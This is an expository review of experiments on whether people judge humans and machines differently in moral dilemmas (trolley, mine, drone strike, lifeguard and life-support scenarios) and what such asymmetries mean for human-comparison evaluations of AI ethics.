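# Different moral standards for people and machines, and what they do to evaluations of AI ethics

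## What is compared when people and machines are judged morally

A human–machine asymmetry occurs when people judge the same act in the same situation differently depending on whether a human or a machine does it. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of moral judgments about human and robot agents. Research has grown quickly since then, and *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) mentions one set of more than 80 randomized experiments. The asymmetry matters when an AI model's ethics are tested by comparing it with people, because the judges in such tests are usually people.

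Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 undergraduates a short story about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. Some students read a version in which a railway worker faced the decision, and others read one in which an artificial intelligence program did. On a 100-point scale of blame, the worker averaged 32 and the program 44, although both had done the same thing. A gap in ratings between a model and a person can therefore come partly or, as here, entirely from the standard that the raters apply rather than from a difference in conduct.

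### The trolley and the footbridge

The students' story is the trolley case, which *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) developed from examples in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). A trolley is about to kill five people who cannot get off the track. Someone at a switch can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case there is no side track, and the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills the bystander.

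Both the side-track and footbridge cases weigh five lives against one, but the one death plays a different role in each. In the side-track case, the death is a side effect. Turning the trolley is enough to save the five, so they would live even if the person on the side track jumped clear. In the footbridge case, the harm is the means of saving the five. If the person dodged the push, the five would die, because the plan depends on that person's body being on the track.

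Many people accept turning the switch but reject the push. The doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas, explains the difference by holding that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when one may not cause it as a means to the same good. Philosophers dispute whether this explains the two verdicts, and Thomson later argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley after all. Joshua Knobe found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so they may call a harm a means partly because they already disapprove of the act, although the doctrine is supposed to explain that disapproval.

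Experimenters don't have to settle that dispute, because they need only two stories with different causal structures. But the stories also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that pushing someone is more direct than operating a switch and takes personal force. If raters judge humans and machines alike in the footbridge case but differently in the switch case, any of these differences could be the reason.

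Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. The utilitarian choice saves the most lives or does the most good overall, even if it harms someone. The rule-based choice, which philosophers call deontological, follows a prohibition or duty, such as not killing, even if more people die. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, give the example of the rule that one should treat people as ends in themselves, never solely as means.

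These names describe the options more than the motives of the people who choose them. In the standard dilemmas, the utilitarian choice is always to act and the rule-based choice is always to hold back, so someone who simply dislikes intervening appears to be following a moral rule. Zhang and colleagues credit this criticism to Gawronski and colleagues and accept that it could affect their own results. Similarly, people who prefer robots that turn the switch might want to save lives, or they might just expect a machine to do something.

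Malle and colleagues moved the trolley case into a mine, where a robot might plausibly work. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering, a fifth stands on a side rail, and either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is at the switch. Researchers have reused this scenario in several later experiments.

### Four questions about one act

An airline mistakenly seats two newlyweds apart. They ask a passenger who has already settled in to swap seats so that they can sit together, and the passenger refuses. The passenger probably should have swapped, but refusing was permissible, since nobody has to give up a seat. Many people would still say that refusing was a little wrong. How much blame the passenger deserves depends on facts that the story leaves out, such as whether the passenger has a bad knee and needs the aisle seat.

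In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya tested this story and three like it with 311 participants. On 100-point scales, people rated the ungenerous choices about 17 points from neutral toward "bad", but also about 9 points from neutral toward "permissible". In later experiments in the series, people's views of the agent's rights predicted their answers on permissibility but not on wrongness, while their views of the agent's character predicted their answers on wrongness but not on permissibility.

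Questions about what an agent should or may do elicit norm judgments. According to *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), people typically make these before the act and treat them as yes-or-no matters. In a wrongness judgment, people label a completed intentional act a moral violation, taking some account of the agent's reasons. For example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame judgments draw on the most information: whether the agent caused the outcome, whether it meant to, what its reasons were, and whether it could and should have prevented the outcome. Blame comes in degrees, and people can also assign it for accidents.

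Questions about permissibility and wrongness also get inconsistent answers in sacrificial dilemmas. Malle returns to the 2015 data, in which 65 percent of the participants asked whether turning the switch was permissible said that it was. If "wrong" were simply the opposite of "permissible", about 35 percent of the participants asked whether the act was wrong should have said yes, but 49 percent did.

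Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked the same people two of the questions. Of 1,002 US adults who read a version of the mine story, 89 answered that the agent should divert the train but that doing so was impermissible, and 43 answered that it was permissible but that the agent should not do it. The answer of the 89 looks contradictory, because anything one should do is surely permissible. A likely explanation is that they took "permissible" to be about the rules and "should" to be about the best thing to do in a terrible situation. An experiment by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, fits this explanation. They told 660 participants that an act was legal, that it was illegal, or nothing about the law, and this information affected ratings of impermissibility almost twice as much as it affected answers to any other question.

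Asking whether an act "should" be done, rather than whether it is "permissible", does not shift judgments consistently across studies. Chen and Xie's participants endorsed the sacrifice more often when the question used "should" (71 percent) than when it used "permissible" (67 percent). But Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's participants judged the utilitarian option more harshly when the question used "should" than when they rated its impermissibility.

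Some psychologists think the wording of the question makes little difference. O'Hara and colleagues varied it across 15 scenarios and found that it accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, which they called negligible. Malle replies that such experiments ask about acts already done and use sliding scales, which encourages people to treat every question as one about how bad the act was. Murray and colleagues instead attribute the small effect to the choice of scenarios. Whoever is right, an effect of 2 percent matters when comparing judgments of people and machines. In the trolley experiment of Zhang and colleagues, changing the agent from a worker to a program accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in blame and about 2 percent in ratings of how moral the behavior was. These percentages come from different designs and are only roughly comparable, but the effect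 of wording can evidently be as large as the effect of the agent.

The choice of question matters more when one of the agents is a machine. A reader can judge whether a robot should turn the switch from little more than the story, but judging how much blame it deserves also requires deciding what the robot knew, what it was trying to do and whether it could have done otherwise. Those details are rarely in the story. Malle cites studies in which blame varied with the justifications that people granted to human and machine agents, while their views of what each agent should do did not. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise conclude that the weight people give to an agent's mental states varies between judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment. A finding that people blame machines more therefore does not prove that they hold machines to a different norm.

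### How a vignette experiment works

Nearly all the evidence on the asymmetry comes from experiments with vignettes, which are short written scenarios. Researchers write two versions of a vignette that differ in a single detail and randomly assign each participant to read one. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, temperament, politics and opinion of technology. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the changed detail is the cause.

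Most researchers show each participant either the human or the machine. People who see both can guess the purpose of the study and adjust their answers to judge the two more alike.

Random assignment accounts for differences between readers, but it cannot control what they imagine when they read the word "robot". One reader may picture faster reflexes and better sensors, while another thinks of the company that built it. The group reading about a robot may then not be judging quite the same situation as the group reading about a person, even though the wording is otherwise the same.

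Zhang and colleagues varied two details at once. The agent was a railway worker or an AI program, and the agent either diverted the trolley or left it alone, which makes four versions of the story. These were the average ratings of blame:

| Agent | Diverts the trolley | Leaves it alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway worker | 31.39 | 31.88 | 31.63 |
| AI program | 46.31 | 41.63 | 43.97 |
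| Gap | 14.92 | 9.75 | 12.34 |

The figure at the bottom right is the main effect of agent, which is that the program received about 12 points more blame, averaged over the two choices. If readers made no distinction between the agents, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand experiments. An interaction is a difference in that gap between the two choices. Here the gap is about 5 points wider when the agent diverts the trolley, but with groups of around 50 students, chance often produces differences like that. So the experiment gives good evidence of a main effect on blame and none of an interaction.

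The same students also rated how permissible and how wrong the act was, but those ratings did not differ reliably between the worker and the program. If the researchers had asked only about permissibility, they would have reported no asymmetry.

In the simplest interaction, people rate the machine lower for one choice and treat the two agents alike for the other. An interaction can also cross over, as in the pattern Malle and Scheutz describe in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, where people blame robots more for inaction than for action and humans more for action than for inaction. In a hypothetical example, a human receives 50 points of blame for diverting the train and 40 for standing by, while a robot receives 40 and 50. Both agents average 45, so the main effect of agent type is zero. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that people judge humans and robots alike,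 even though the raters applied opposite standards to them.

The two patterns also need different corrections. If raters take the same number of points off every machine, a researcher can estimate the deduction and add it back. No single correction works for an interaction, because the size of the penalty, and perhaps its direction, depends on what the machine chose.

### Three kinds of comparative evaluation

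A comparative evaluation is any test that scores a model's moral conduct or answers against those of people. In the vignette experiments, participants judge an act that the researchers describe identically for a person and a machine, so any difference in ratings can only come from the participants. Researchers can learn a good deal from these experiments about how people judge, but nothing about how any real AI system behaves.

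In other evaluations, researchers collect real answers to moral questions from models and from people, and ask raters which are better. These answers differ in both text and source, and the raters may know or guess the source. A lower score for the model could reflect a worse answer, a harsher standard for machines, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The remaining method scores models without a rater. Researchers first ask people a set of moral questions, store the most common answers as a key, and count how often a model agrees with it. Different standards for people and machines can still affect the score, because the people who supplied the key were normally thinking about what a person should do. Chen and Xie observe that much of the research on aligning AI with human values takes as its benchmark human conduct in the same situation. If people want a machine to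 act differently from a person, a model that does so loses points.

Such scores are valid if they support the conclusion that someone draws from them, so a test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Suppose that raters who know which answers came from a model give the model's answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and people's answers 4.2. This supports the conclusion that these raters thought less of the model's answers. To conclude that the model reasons worse about ethics, one must also assume that a 4 means the same thing for both sources, a property that psychologists call measurement invariance. Or suppose that a model matches a human answer key on 80 percent of the questions. This shows that its answers resemble those of the people who wrote the key. Calling the model 80 percent ethical also assumes that the key is right and that what is right for a person is right for a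 machine in the same position.

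## Who should sacrifice one to save many, and who is blamed

The claim that people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans goes back to a dilemma in which a repairman or a robot can save four miners on a runaway train by diverting it toward a fifth. Malle and colleagues presented it to 316 people in two online experiments. They reported that people expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more for not diverting the train.

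### The original result

Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give the average blame from the 2015 research, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Diverts the train | Leaves it alone | Extra blame for diverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Robot | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Robot minus repairman | −20 | +17 | −37 |

The figure at the bottom right is the interaction. The repairman gets 48 points more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, and the robot gets only 11 more, a difference of 37. The bottom row gives the same result, since the robot gets 20 points less than the repairman for diverting the train and 17 points more for leaving it alone. Agent has almost no main effect, because the repairman averages 36 over the two choices and the robot 34.5.

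Answers about wrongness differed even more sharply. Of the participants who read about the repairman, 49 percent thought it wrong to divert the train and 15 percent thought it wrong not to. Of those who read about the robot, 13 percent thought it wrong to divert the train and 30 percent thought it wrong not to.

The blame ratings did not reverse in this way. People blamed the robot more than the repairman for leaving the train alone, but they still blamed the robot 11 points more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. Malle and Scheutz found a full reversal in their later studies, but it did not appear in the larger experiments described below.

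The evidence about norms was weaker from the start. About 74 percent of participants said the robot was permitted to divert the train, compared with 65 percent for the repairman. When the researchers reanalyzed these answers years later, they found that chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Participants had also said only that the act was permitted, not that the agent ought to do it. The claim that people "expected" the robot to make the sacrifice therefore relied heavily on how they judged the agents afterward.

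### Japan and the American replications

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) tested whether the result would hold outside the United States. They predicted that norms would vary with culture but blame would not. They based the first prediction on relational mobility, which is how readily people in a society leave old relationships and form new ones. Mobility is lower in Japan, and earlier research had linked low mobility to greater reluctance to sacrifice one person for several. Since a robot has no lifelong relationships to protect, they expected Japanese participants to be more willing to let a robot make the sacrifice than a human. Blame depends on working out causes, intentions and reasons, which they thought people everywhere do in much the same way.

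In the first experiment, 503 Japanese adults gave usable answers to a translation of the mine story. About 65 percent said the robot was permitted to divert the train, and 55 percent said the same of the repairman. This 10-point gap was statistically significant, but it was hardly bigger than the 8-point gap in the original American data, so it was not evidence of a cultural difference. The American gap was not significant, mainly because the sample was small.

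The blame ratings followed the American pattern, but more weakly. For diverting the train, the robot received 36 points of blame and the repairman 38. For leaving it alone, the robot received 30 and the repairman 22. The interaction is about 10 points, compared with 37 in 2015.

Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The Japanese interaction was 0.18. Komatsu and colleagues also describe a series of American replications by Scheutz and Malle, unpublished at the time, with more than 3,000 participants in total and an average interaction of 0.25. People blamed robots and humans differently only when the agent did not intervene, and their norms for the two were indistinguishable.

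In those replications, participants still blamed the robot more than the human for standing by, but they no longer blamed it less for making the sacrifice, and the difference in norms disappeared. Effects often shrink like this after a small first experiment, because averages from small groups vary widely by chance. An experiment is also more likely to attract notice when chance has enlarged the difference than when it has hidden it.

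Most people favor diverting the train in the switch story, so the researchers used a case that divides opinion more evenly in their second experiment. The agent could stop the train by opening a chute to drop coal onto the tracks, but a worker standing behind the coal cart would fall through and die. After exclusions, the analysis covered 712 students in Japan and 422 online participants in the United States.

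This time the two countries differed on norms. Among the Japanese, 51 percent said the robot was permitted to open the chute and 40 percent said so of the human. The American figures were 55 and 57 percent. This difference fits the theory of relational mobility, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of culture, because the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans averaged 37.

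Blame again differed only for inaction. The robot received 42 points and the human 41 for opening the chute, compared with 24 and 14 for keeping it closed. The American sample alone did not show a reliable gap for inaction. The researchers point to its smaller size and to earlier American data in which the chute story produced a gap about as large as the Japanese one.

They also looked separately at participants who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that the agent kept it closed. In this group, the robot received almost 17 points more blame than the human in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues regard this as the most meaningful comparison because, they say, these participants saw inaction as violating a norm. But, as with the airline seat, someone who thinks opening the chute is permissible can also think leaving it closed is permissible. Selecting people by their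 answers also weakens the random assignment, since Japanese participants were more willing to call the act permissible for a robot. The gap of about 9 points in the whole sample is the safer estimate.

### The drone strike

In another dilemma, people judged the human more harshly for refusing the sacrifice. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, adapts the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to fire a missile at terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI without a body then decides either to launch the missile or to cancel the strike. Launching is the utilitarian choice, because it risks the child's life to prevent an attack on many people.

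The first of three experiments had 720 participants. Among those who read about the pilot, 26 percent thought it wrong to cancel the strike and 15 percent thought it wrong to launch. For the two machines combined, the figures were 20 percent for canceling and 28 percent for launching. Blame followed the same pattern. After the researchers subtracted the overall differences between agents and between choices, canceling brought the pilot about 7 points more blame than launching did, and brought the machines about 7 points less. By contrast, in the mine, holding back had counted more heavily against the robot.

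The researchers considered two explanations. People might think a pilot has a stronger duty than a machine to launch, or they might think both have the same duty but accept different excuses. In the second and third experiments, the researchers asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. About 83 percent said the pilot should launch, compared with 83 percent for the AI and 80 percent for the drone. Yet in the second experiment, people again blamed the pilot and the AI differently. With agreement this high, a difference in norms would be hard to detect, so a more divisive strike might still reveal one. But such a difference can't easily explain the blame ratings in this story.

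Malle and colleagues proposed that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command. A pilot who launches the strike is carrying out an approved decision, which partly excuses killing a child, while a pilot who cancels is defying that decision. People may see an AI or an autonomous drone as outside the chain of command, so that approval from above neither excuses a launch nor makes cancelling more blameworthy.

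The third experiment tested this by changing how independent each agent seemed. In one version, the pilot checked in with the commanders and received full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot had received over 20 points more blame for canceling than for launching, but the gap was only 8.5 points for the authorized pilot. The researchers also removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, after which the difference between pilot and drone was too small to distinguish from chance.

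Both results are in the direction the explanation predicts, but neither is strong. Chance would produce a change like the one for the authorized pilot about seven times in a hundred. A difference that stops being statistically reliable may have shrunk only a little. The researchers call the evidence tentative. If their explanation is right, though, the mine and drone results are compatible, because nobody has given the repairman an order, so he isn't defying anyone if he leaves the train alone.

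### People who refuse to blame a machine

The averages from the Japanese, American and drone experiments leave out many of the participants who read about a machine. When researchers ask participants to explain their ratings, some write that a robot "doesn't have a moral compass", or that it only follows its program and its designers are to blame. Komatsu and colleagues call this moral disqualification. The researchers use a program to search for telltale phrases, check the results by hand, and exclude the people who gave such answers.

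| Experiment | Machine | Participants who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier US studies, combined | Robot | 32% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | Robot | 16% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, Japan | Robot | 19% |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, US | Robot | 25% |
| Malle and colleagues, drone strike | AI | 29% |
| Malle and colleagues, drone strike | Autonomous drone | 51% |

Whether people reject a machine as a moral agent depends on the question they are asked as well as on the machine. In the chute experiment, about 5 percent of participants rejected the robot as a moral agent when explaining what it was permitted to do, and 18 percent did so when explaining how much blame it deserved. Someone can consistently think that a robot must follow a rule and that it can't be guilty of breaking one. Japanese participants rejected robots as moral agents less often than Americans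 did. They also credited robots with more feelings and self-control, but these beliefs did not predict the difference in rejections.

In the drone study, most of the excluded participants had given the machine little or no blame, so leaving them out raises the machine's average blame. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between launching and canceling, which is their main interest. It does affect claims like "people blame robots more for holding back", which depend on comparing a machine's average directly with a human's.

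In the chute experiment, for example, 151 of the 703 people who read about the robot across the two countries, or about 21 percent, refused to treat it as a moral agent. Suppose all of them would have given it zero blame, whatever it did. Putting them back into the analysis lowers the robot's average blame from 24 to 19 for keeping the chute closed and from 42 to 33 for opening it, while the human's averages stay at 14 and 41. The robot's extra blame for inaction falls from 9 points to about 4, and the robot now receives about 8 points less blame than the human for opening the chute. The interaction grows from about 8 points to 12, but the natural summary of the result would change from "people blame robots more for standing by" to "people blame robots less for killing".

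Excluding participants also makes the two groups less alike. Researchers remove people who doubt that machines can be moral agents from the group judging the machine, but people with the same doubts stay in the group judging the human because nothing prompts them to mention those doubts. In the drone condition, researchers therefore compare the more accepting half of one group with all of the other.

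Keeping every participant in the analysis also solves only part of the problem. Some people give a robot zero blame because they think it acted well, and others because they think robots can't deserve blame, but an average treats these answers as the same. Readers need the refusal rate and the averages with and without the participants who refused to assign blame.

### When the victim is the means

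In the original mine story, the side rail itself slows the train, so the single miner's death is a side effect. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the miner slows the train. Of their 199 participants, 36 percent thought it wrong to direct the train at the miner and 16 percent thought it wrong not to. Average blame was 42 points for acting and 22 for not acting. Neither wrongness nor blame judgments differed reliably between the robot and the repairman.

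One interpretation is that people allow a robot more freedom than a human to cause a death as a side effect, but hold both to the same standard when the death is the means of saving others. Scheutz and Malle give two reasons for caution. The 2015 text was slightly ambiguous, so some of its readers may have seen the miner's death as a means, perhaps more often when the agent was human. The new text also used the phrases "can be saved" and "would survive" about the four miners, and this more hopeful wording alone could have changed the answers.

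The experiment was also too small to rule out an asymmetry. If the true interaction was 0.25, the average in the American replications, an experiment with 199 participants would have less than a 50% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 500 participants.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with the footbridge case. Their three experiments had 626 participants in total. In the first, on the trolley dilemma, the students blamed the AI program more than the human and rated its conduct as less moral. In the second, on the footbridge dilemma, participants rated pushing the bystander as less moral, less permissible, more wrong and more blameworthy than doing nothing, with no reliable difference between the human and the AI. A third experiment with both dilemmas produced the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the thought of pushing someone provokes an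 emotional reaction that keeps people from giving much thought to who is doing the pushing.

The chute story shows that an unpleasant method doesn't always remove the asymmetry. Dropping a worker onto the tracks is more graphic than turning a switch, and participants blamed agents heavily for it. Yet they still judged the robot more harshly for holding back. In that story the coal stopped the train, so the worker's death was a side effect. Whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect may therefore matter more than how gruesome the act is, but no large enough experiment has varied the two independently. Hristova and Grinberg, in *Should Robots Kill?*, used both kinds of dilemma with a human, a humanoid robot and an automated system, but Komatsu and colleagues consider that sample too small for a close comparison.

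Scheutz and Malle also found that people's standards shift when they judge both agents in turn. Of the participants who judged the repairman first, 14 percent thought it was wrong for him to hold back, compared with 35 percent of those who had just judged a robot that held back. The researchers speculate that once people have a robot in mind, holding back looks like passive machine behavior, and they expect more of a human. Each group had only about 50 people, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But a test that shows raters a human and a machine side by side may well produce different judgments from one that shows them separately.

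### What remains of the utilitarian machine

The train and trolley experiments in which the death is a side effect can be compared directly. The figures below are the machine's average blame minus the human's, so a positive number means people blamed the machine more.

| Experiment | Agent sacrifices one | Agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, switch, US | −20 | +17 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | −2 | +8 |
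| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, Japan and US | +1 | +9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, trolley | +15 | +10 |

In all four experiments, people blamed the machine more than the human for letting the larger group die, usually by about 10 points (right-hand column). Blame for making the sacrifice varied more, from 20 points less for the machine to 15 points more (left-hand column). If people wanted machines to be more utilitarian, they should blame a machine less than a human for making the sacrifice, but that result was clear only in the 2015 experiment.

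They should also say beforehand that the machine ought to make the sacrifice, or at least that it has more of a right to. Americans mostly don't. Their norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable in the large series of replications, within 2 points of each other in the chute story, and within about 3 points in the drone strike. Japanese participants were an exception. In both experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, they were about 10 points more likely to permit the sacrifice when a robot would make it. But even in those experiments, only about half to two-thirds of participants thought the robot was permitted to make the sacrifice.

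The difference that remains is mostly that people are more lenient toward a human who refuses to kill one person to save several than toward a machine that makes the same choice. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine a human's reasons for refusing but have trouble imagining a robot's. This leniency depends on the situation, since in the drone strike people blamed the human more than the machine for refusing. There may be no asymmetry when an agent has plainly broken a norm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents more for violating a norm than for conforming to it, and that this difference was the same for humans and machines.

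Even the extra blame for not acting may have little to do with saving the most lives, because in all these dilemmas the utilitarian choice is also the choice to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* separates saving the most lives from acting by using a rescue in which doing nothing isn't an option. There, people judged a robot more favorably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident.

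## Blame in medicine, driving, rescue, discrimination and money

In dilemmas about runaway trains, people tend to blame a machine more than a human for not intervening. In other kinds of decisions, they are sometimes stricter with machines and sometimes more lenient, depending on the domain. Even within a single story, they can be stricter or more lenient depending on what the researcher asks.

### Rescue at sea

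*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports seven experiments with 3,752 participants, plus a public survey, based on one accident scenario. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters.

In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the lifeguard's choice from 1 to 7. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

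About 19,000 people answered the survey, which the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio put on its website. On average, they gave the robot 6.3 out of 7 for saving the fisherman and 2.9 for saving the two drunk motorboaters. In a second version, where a motor failure caused the crash and nobody was at fault, the averages were 4.9 for saving the fisherman and 5.1 for saving the motorboaters, so people cared far more about who had caused the accident than about the number of lives. The survey had no human lifeguard, so it doesn't show whether people want anything different from a person than from a robot.

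Three larger experiments did include a human lifeguard, and they separated the effect of the number of people from the effect of fault. In two of them, either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk. In the third, either everyone was drunk or everyone was sober. The figures below are the robot's average acceptability rating minus the human's on the 7-point scale, so a negative number means participants judged the robot more harshly.

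| The lifeguard's choice | English speakers | Czech speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one person at fault, not two innocent people | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Saves two people at fault, not one innocent person | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Saves one person rather than two, with fault equal | −0.49 | not tested |
| Saves two people rather than one, with fault equal | −0.05 | not tested |

People judge the robot most harshly in the first row, where its choice is wrong in terms of both lives saved and fault. In the third row, where fault gives no reason to prefer either boat, they judge a robot more harshly than a human for saving fewer lives. They do expect a robot to count lives, as a utilitarian machine would, but in this story they also expect it to consider who caused the accident, and fault usually matters more to them.

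Participants broadly agreed on what a human or robot lifeguard should do, but the robot lost more approval for making the wrong choice. In the pooled experiments, people approved of the robot less than the human for saving the party at fault, by 0.29 standard deviations. For saving the innocent party, the gap was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The penalty did not appear in every experiment. In one with 446 participants, the choice was between saving the fisherman and saving one drunk motorboater, so the numbers were equal, and participants did not reliably judge the human and robot lifeguards differently. With only one consideration to weigh, the right answer may have seemed too obvious for it to matter whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot.

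### Turning off life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the basic story, set in 2051, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident, and a human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness. The doctor then either turns off the ventilator keeping him alive or leaves it on. Participants rated six statements about the decision, and the researchers combined their answers into an approval score from 1 to 7.

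In the first experiment, with 628 English speakers, the human doctor received 0.76 points more approval than the robot for turning off the ventilator (roughly 0.6 standard deviations). Among 301 Czech speakers, the gap was 0.52 points (a little over 0.4 standard deviations). Neither group reliably rated the human and the robot differently for leaving the ventilator on.

Like the robot lifeguard, the hospital robot lost approval for only one of its two options. But the lifeguard lost approval for the option that people thought was worse, while the hospital robot lost it for turning the ventilator off, which participants in both samples generally preferred. So the idea that people are especially hard on machines that choose badly fits the lifeguard result but not the hospital one.

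The penalty remained even when a human made the final decision. In two further experiments, one doctor or AI recommended turning off the ventilator and another made the decision. Participants gave all-human teams more approval than teams that included an AI, by 0.57 points in a Finnish sample and 0.77 in an English-speaking one. A larger experiment, with 1,154 participants, also tested the decision to keep the ventilator on. The more of the process AI handled, the less people approved of turning the ventilator off, but they approved of keeping it on equally regardless of AI's role.

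Laakasuo and colleagues report two conditions in which the gap disappeared. One is keeping the patient on life support. The evidence for this is fairly good, since it held in three experiments, but a later experiment that also described each doctor's competence did find a gap.

The evidence for the other condition is weaker. In the fourth study, 830 participants read about a terminally ill patient who is conscious, feels as if he is suffocating, and repeatedly asks the doctor to end his suffering. The doctor either never starts treatment, withdraws the respirator, gives pain relief that also causes death, or sedates the patient so deeply that he dies. According to the paper's abstract, the gap disappeared for active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection. In the results, it disappeared only when the doctor withdrew the respirator. People still approved less of the robot than of the human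 doctor for medically assisted death, as they did for the other two options.

Even for the respirator, it is too strong to say that the gap "disappeared". The human doctor received 0.29 points more approval than the robot, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The true gap could be zero or as large as the one in the Czech experiment with the comatose patient. The first analysis also found no reliable evidence that the gap varied among the four treatments. A patient's request may well make people more willing to accept a robot's decision, but this experiment can't show this.

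Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers give the idea some support. In them, a human or robot nurse had to decide whether to medicate a patient who refused treatment. People approved equally of a human nurse who forced the medication and one who respected the refusal, but they accepted the robot only if it respected the refusal.

### Who should make the decision

Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked participants who should be allowed to make a decision, whereas participants in the lifeguard and life-support experiments judged the decision itself. In most of Bigman and Gray's nine studies, participants rated how much they agreed with three statements about a human or a machine: that it was appropriate for it to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. The researchers combined the answers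 into a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery, patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

These gaps are at least twice the size of the pooled gap for lifeguards who save the party at fault. Some of the difference may come from the descriptions. The parole story compared a government supercomputer with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, and all participants read that victims' emotional testimony was important. The first surgery and missile stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When the researchers removed that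 phrase from the missile story, the gap was still about one standard deviation, so the phrase can't account for most of that gap.

Someone can think that a machine should not make a decision and still judge the decision fairly once it is made. People approved of the robot lifeguard about as much as the human one for saving an innocent person, and of the robot doctor about as much as the human one for leaving the ventilator on. General aversion to machines making decisions therefore cannot fully explain the other results, because it would lower approval of everything a robot did.

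Bigman and Gray also looked for ways to make machines more acceptable. They asked 100 people who should decide about the risky surgery. Four chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine. In the life-support experiments, however, an AI's recommendation lowered approval of a human doctor's decision. The results may differ because people choosing among the three options could see that the advice was added to the doctor's judgment, while people reading about a single team had no such comparison.

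In a further experiment, people's preference for a doctor or a machine could depend on whether they compared the two directly. When participants had to choose between a doctor and a machine that both succeeded 75 percent of the time, only 7 percent chose the machine. When the machine's success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent chose the machine. Other participants read about only one of the two and rated whether it should decide. Their ratings still favored the doctor, and raising the success rate from 75 to 95 percent made no reliable difference.

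### The pilot and the general

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that autonomous weapons could create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does serious harm and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In the experiment, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, either an experienced human or an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions", bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The researchers analyzed the answers of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany.

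People thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or an AI was flying. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 0.3 standard deviations, and a massacre of surrendering soldiers may seem so wrong that the ratings have little room to differ. But the same participants held the human pilot more morally responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany.

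By contrast, participants in all three countries held the general more responsible after sending the AI than after sending the human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. Averaged over the pilot and the general, responsibility did not differ reliably between the two versions. These ratings suggest that much of the responsibility moved from the AI pilot to the general who sent it. A researcher who asked only about the pilot would have concluded that people are lenient toward machines.

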